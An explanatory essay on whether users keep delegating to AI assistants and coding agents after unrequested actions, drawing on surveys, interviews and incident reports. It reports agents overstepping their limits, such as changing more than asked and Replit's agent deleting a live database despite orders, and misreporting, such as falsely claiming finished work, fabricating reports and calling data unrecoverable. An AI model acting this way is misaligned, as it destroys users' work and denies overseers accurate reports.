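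Apologies often fall short, even when worded sincerely. A University of Michigan article by Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which apologies did not always restore trust in robots. Research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as violations accumulate, and that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that tried a simpler repair.

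Promises are a particular risk with AI assistants because an assistant's later behaviour may not match its words. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of AI agents built on language models, points out that a model may apologise, give repairing trust as the reason, and then choose not to cooperate. An assistant that promises never to touch folders again may have no record of the promise a week later.

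Changing the behaviour works better. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research on robots in which showing people that a system had improved raised trust above its starting level. After an overreach, the assistant could put the files back, list what it had moved and offer a setting that makes it ask before it reorganises anything. If the software enforces that setting, the user doesn't have to trust the assistant to ask first.

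### Choices between keeping and quitting

A user who dislikes one thing her assistant does can restrict that behavior and keep the rest, which participants in the 2015 experiments could not do. This makes a failure less likely to end delegation altogether.

When people can delegate a task to an AI and check the result, they often do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) let participants reject an AI's help, delegate fully, or delegate and check the result. Over 392 trials, they chose to check in 58.7%, rejected help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust in the AI as high, they kept control in 79.3% of trials. If the experiment had offered only full delegation or none, participants would have had to choose differently in most trials, and a careful user could have looked averse to the AI.

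The students who used OpenClaw reacted similarly after seeing it send an email unchecked. Of the 20, none said they would refuse to use it, nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. On average they strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5). These are stated intentions from students paid $20 to take part, but they suggest that people respond to this sort of failure by narrowing what the agent may do. This fits the earlier finding that people keep using an imperfect model when they have even a little control over its forecasts.

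The user's alternative to the assistant also differs between her two decisions. In the laboratory, participants could replace the model with a human forecast that took little effort to make. If the user stops giving the assistant files to fix, she has to fix them herself, so she is more likely to keep handing over that work. But nobody was going to reorganise the folder, so she loses almost nothing by forbidding the assistant to tidy, and that permission is easy to withdraw.

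### Three responses to the broken script

The user can stop using the assistant, require it to ask before doing anything she didn't request, or change nothing. Suppose that after the failure she expects to have another 100 files to fix. If, as before, 95% of fixes succeed, each success saves 10 minutes, and each failure wastes 60, the requested work saves her 650 minutes.

Suppose also that the assistant would reorganise something unasked in 20 of those 100 tasks. Eighteen of the reorganisations would save her 2 minutes each, and the other two would each break something that takes an hour to repair, so she would lose 84 minutes overall. If the assistant asked first, each question would take her a minute to answer.

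| Response | Minutes saved over 100 files |
|---|---|
| Stop using the assistant | 0 |
| Change nothing | 566 |
| Forbid unrequested changes | 650 |
| Require approval, and she refuses the two harmful changes | 666 |
| Require approval, and she approves everything | 546 |

She would lose far more time by giving up the assistant than by any other response, because she would lose its fixes along with its tidying. Even if she couldn't prevent the tidying, keeping the assistant would leave her worse off only if each breakage took more than about 5 hours and 43 minutes to repair.

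Requiring approval helps only if she notices the harmful changes. If she approves everything, she does worse than under the existing arrangement, because she suffers the same damage and also has to answer 20 questions. She knows her own files, so she has a fair chance of noticing if she reads each request properly. Limiting the questions to unrequested changes helps, since a question before each of the 100 requested fixes would use up the 100-minute advantage of approval over the existing arrangement.

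Changing nothing is the best response if the damage is easy to reverse. If an undo button cut the time lost to each breakage from 60 minutes to 5, the tidying would save her 26 minutes overall, and changing nothing would save 676 minutes, more than any other response. These figures exclude how much she minds finding her folders rearranged, and the students' reactions to the unannounced file suggest that some people would mind even when nothing broke.

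The figures also depend on the assistant obeying the new rule. If she tells it to leave her folders alone and it moves one anyway, she can no longer blame the failure on a wrong guess about what she wanted. She also loses the easy remedy of setting a rule, since the assistant may ignore one, and she would have to block its access to her files or stop using it.

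## What users of AI assistants and agents do after a failure

Coding agents are AI tools that write code, run commands and change files on the user's computer, and they sometimes do things nobody asked for. Many programmers already have to choose whether to quit the agent, restrict it or carry on when this happens. Their choices are the closest available evidence on whether one failed unrequested action ends delegation, although nearly all of it comes from people who still use the tools.

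### How permissions change with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch on automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's 2026 analysis of how people use this setting. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

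Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift in how users supervise. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users typically respond to a bad step by stopping it, without withdrawing the agent's general permission to act.

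Someone with 750 sessions has almost certainly seen many failures. If each one led to lasting restrictions, automatic approval should become rarer with experience, but it becomes more common among people who keep using the product. Part of the rise may be unrelated to trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing the setting to suit them.

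Quitting could also produce some of the rise. Suppose that 25 of 100 new users automatically approve 60% of their sessions and the other 75 approve 8%, for an average of 21%. If 20 from the first group and 10 from the second remain after 750 sessions, the average is 43%, even though nobody has changed a setting. Quitting would have to be heavy and very uneven between the groups to explain the whole rise, so habits probably do change, but the published curve cannot show by how much.

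A later report by Anthropic has the same limitation. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to track what people do after a failure. It also reports that the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but that average excludes people who stopped using it.

### When an agent does more than the user asked

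Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested.

So about half of these developers had experienced something like the reorganised folder and were still using agents. This shows that people can keep using agents after one oversteps, but not how often overstepping makes them stop, because the researchers recruited only current users.

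Developers also stop using agents for some tasks while still using them for others. In the same survey, 59% said they worked without an agent when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task.

Of the developers who had stepped in over excessive changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. The wish for a check-in seems to follow the particular problem rather than a general tendency to tick more boxes, because only 14 of the 70 pairs of complaints and check-ins that Wu and colleagues tested showed a significant association, and most of those 14 concerned the scope of the work.

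Developers who knew about agent failures were not more careful when an agent asked for permission. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about someone else's deleted data probably affects people less than losing their own.

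Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, the file that introduces it to readers. In both cases the agent stayed within its technical permissions, so no permission system would have stopped it. The users were surprised because it had gone beyond the task.

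Of the 107 people who answered a follow-up survey's questions about permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. But 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably several times.

One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A user who starts requiring the assistant to ask for approval after a failure, and a month later approves everything unread, may not have regained trust in it.

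This weakens the case for requiring approval and refusing the harmful changes, the option that looked best in the worked example of the broken script. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own standing rules blocked less overreach than approving actions one by one or having another model review them. Most of the overreach went ahead because a person had explicitly approved it.

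Refusing an agent's requests does not always resolve a user's doubts either. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while looking for a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. A user in that position might conclude that restricting the agent doesn't work and that the only option left is to stop using it.

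How much freedom developers allow AI depends much more on the person than on the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy across 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, while differences between the kinds of work explained 2.1%. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues wanted much more control over an email than over a search for a file, which seems to conflict with this result. The reason may be that an email reaches somebody else at once, whereas writing tests and writing documentation are both private, reversible work on a code base. Much of the variation in the survey also remains unexplained, and some of it must come from individuals treating different jobs differently.

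*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system for adjusting how independently coding agents work, reports that developers often discover how much oversight they want only by working with an agent, and that they do not want one uniform level. A user who chooses a tighter setting after a failure may therefore have learned how much oversight she prefers, without trusting the assistant less in general.

### Would users delegate again?

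*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most directly addresses what users do after an agent fails. The researchers began with 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to find posts in which a user complained about how an agent had carried out a delegated task. They identified 6,623 separate failures and sorted them into 23 types.

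In 498 of these failures (7.5%), the agent acted outside the scope of the task, and in another 276 (4.2%) it took consequential steps without asking. Only 81 complaints (1.2%) were about agents that asked too often. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and the types of failure they complained about most were not the ones a separate group of users had met most often. The counts are therefore evidence that overreach annoys people enough to write about it, but they don't measure how common it is.

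Mittal and colleagues surveyed that separate group of 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types and rated how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate in future.

Users' willingness to delegate again depended on the type of failure (p = 0.004), which is direct evidence that errors do not all affect delegation in the same way. The types differed even more clearly in how serious people found them (test statistic 115, compared with 43 for willingness to delegate). Users may thus agree that one failure is much worse than another without changing their plans by as much.

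Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, too few to rank the types with much confidence. Participants did not rate their willingness before reading a scenario, so their answers can't show how far a failure would lower it. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and earlier experiments showed that people's stated opinions of a machine can differ from their choices.

At the start of the study, participants described a time when an agent had let them down on a delegated task. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. But when participants read the scenarios, every type of failure turned out to have happened to at least one of them. For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced an agent's excessive flattery or apologies, though nobody had mentioned this unprompted. If people who go on using agents forget most failures, most failures probably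 did not change their behaviour much.

Participants also thought the most serious types of failure were the hardest to notice. A user cannot react to an overreach that she never discovers. The user discovered the assistant's tidying only because it broke a script. If the script had kept working, she might have gone on delegating for months while the assistant rearranged more folders.

### Help that nobody asked for

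Some AI assistants offer help without being asked, so researchers can observe how people respond when that help is unwelcome. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such a feature to an AI assistant in a code editor made by the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days in 2025. The feature made 229 offers, and developers could open, dismiss or ignore each one.

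Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that came just after they had saved finished work to the project's history, and 46% of the 35 that came when a request looked ambiguous. The least welcome offers came just after a developer had rejected one of the AI's edits. Developers opened 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%, and one developer said the offers felt "like advertisement".

A rejected edit is a small failure, so these dismissals show roughly how people treat further unrequested help right after a failed attempt. People still opened nearly a third of the offers. But Kuo and colleagues did not randomize when the offers appeared. People are in the middle of a task when they reject an edit but have time to look at suggestions when they finish a piece of work, so the timing could explain the gap without any loss of trust. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the study had so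 few offers and participants.

The rates at which developers opened the offers stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers on which the feature was active fell from 18 to 8, so the stable rates do not rule out cumulative harm from bad suggestions. Because the data are anonymous, the researchers cannot tell whether those who stopped were annoyed or busy. Ten of the 18 did not continue to use the feature after the required five days, but the researchers take continued use by the other eight as a sign of lasting value.

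Of those who completed the study, only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, but 66% said the feature helped them finish tasks faster. One developer reported that applying the suggestions "messed up the code file", so he or she copied them, undid the changes and pasted the text into the right place by hand.

The feature changed code only after the developer accepted a suggestion. An earlier version opened the chat panel automatically, but developers who tested it found even this intrusive, so the designers replaced it with a small notice. The experiment therefore tested reactions to unrequested advice. A bad suggestion usually took one click to dismiss, while finding a broken script can take an hour, so the results probably understate how people react to an unrequested action that goes wrong.

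### Rising use and falling trust

Large surveys show that people in general can come to trust a tool less and use it more. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), published by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that adoption rose and trust fell in the site's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. The share with a positive view of the tools fell to 60% from more than 70% in 2024.

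Sceptical newcomers can't explain all of the drop. If everyone who used or planned to use AI had answered the question about trust, and the extra 8 people in every 100 all distrusted the tools, trust in the group would have fallen from 43% to 39%, because (0.43 × 76) / 84 = 0.39. The rest of the drop must come from existing users becoming less trusting, or from a different mix of people answering the survey.

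Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's survey choose to take part, so they may not represent developers in general. In 2025, Stack Overflow also changed its question from whether respondents use AI tools to how often they do. In McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive says trust fell from about 40% to about 30%, and describes a gap between use of the tools and confidence in them.

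Agents have spread despite similar doubts. ADTmag (2026), a technology news site, reports that 87% of respondents to the 2025 survey were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, and 81% about security and privacy. Wu and colleagues cite the share of developers using agents as 31% in the same survey and 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. The two samples may differ, but use would probably not have nearly doubled if many people had abandoned agents after their first bad experience.

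These surveys do not follow the same people from year to year, so one group may have lost trust and stopped using the tools while a larger group started. Wu's sample gives better evidence that one person can hold both views. Half of the 203 developers agreed that agents reduced their workload and also found at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as tracking changes across files, very or extremely demanding. In the same survey, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, but 76% thought agents justified their cost.

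Wu and colleagues found that developers' views on whether agents were worth the money depended mainly on how often they ran into problems with them. This would be expected if people weigh an agent's failures against its benefits, but not if they stop delegating after the first failure.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, the interview study of people who kept using AI after mistakes, reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots. It argues that users who felt strongly early on that AI let them do more continued to value it despite failures, and that trust may not drive use. One participant explained that if only a small percentage of the output was wrong, and a mistake would have little impact, "it's worth the risk." This is the break-even calculation, and it implies that he would reconsider if the impact were large.

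### When the damage is serious

In a much larger and well-known failure in July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for making software, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, had been working with the agent for nine days, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes a press report. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

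The deletion was worse than an unrequested action, because Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, a follow-up on his own site, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. He also said the agent had fabricated reports and wrongly claimed the data could not be recovered. On X, as quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, he asked how anyone "could use it in production if it ignores all orders". A failure this severe would be very likely to end delegation.

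SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin went on using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". Replit had recovered the data and, within days, released changes that dealt with many of the problems. The SaaStr article still expressed doubt about whether someone without a developer should use such tools for commercial apps that hold customer data. Lemkin seems to have narrowed what he would trust the tool with.

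This case shows only that a severe failure does not always end delegation. It was also unusually favourable to the vendor, because the data was recovered and the company, under public scrutiny, fixed the causes quickly. A user whose folder is left in disorder will normally get neither a recovery nor a quick fix. No one would have written about a user who lost a database and quietly moved to another product.

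Organisations can take the same middle course. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it took unwanted actions, and later restored limited access with monitoring.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to experience an assistant's failed unrequested action and then measured what they delegated to it afterwards. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study all did the same five tasks and stated their intentions at the end. Mittal's participants rated written scenarios, and Kuo's developers received offers they could decline.

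In a suitable experiment, participants could set up a folder of files and a script that depends on it, then work through 20 similar jobs. For each job, they would choose whether to give it to an assistant or spend about ten minutes doing it themselves. They would earn money for finished work, so refusing help would cost them money. On the fifth job, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the assistant's work.

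| Version | Requested job | Unrequested action |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Done correctly | None |
| Harmless extra | Done correctly | Reorganises the folder, and nothing breaks |
| Failed extra | Done correctly | Reorganises the folder and breaks the script |
| Plain error | Done wrongly, with the same repair time as a broken script | None |

Comparing the failed extra with the clean version would measure the total effect of a failed unrequested action. Comparing it with the harmless extra would show how much of that effect comes from the damage, and comparing it with the plain error would show whether people mind a mistake more when they didn't ask for the action.

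From the sixth round on, the researchers would separately record whether the participant gives the assistant the next job and which permission setting she chooses. She could change the setting at any time to let the assistant act freely, make it ask before doing anything extra, or limit it to the requested work. The study would count anyone who left as no longer delegating. To measure how much participants value permission, it could also have them bid for it, as in the experiment with the diagram-drawing tool.

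Testing for algorithm aversion after an error also requires a human comparison. Other participants would receive the same work, with or without the failed unrequested action, but would believe it came from a remote human assistant.

Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because it would take so many participants. Suppose 80% of people in the clean group would hand over the next job, and a failed unrequested action lowers this to 70%. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. To show that the drop is specific to the AI, assuming reliance on a human assistant stays at 80%, it would need about 540 people in each of four groups, or roughly 2,200 in total. Measuring each person's choices before and after the failure would reduce the number of people needed, but the studies of real assistants described here had between 15 and 203 participants.

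Companies that make assistants could learn from their own records by comparing each user's settings before and after the user reverses an unrequested change, as long as they include users who left. Because failures are not random, the results still might not apply to all users. People who attempt difficult jobs or give the assistant a lot of freedom probably experience more failures, and they may respond differently from everyone else.

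It would be unethical for a company to damage customers' files on purpose to study their reactions, but it could randomly vary what happens after failures that occur anyway. For half of the users who report an unwanted change, the assistant could start asking before it does anything extra, while the other half kept their existing settings. Comparing how many in each group still delegate a month later would show whether a narrower permission keeps people who would otherwise have quit.
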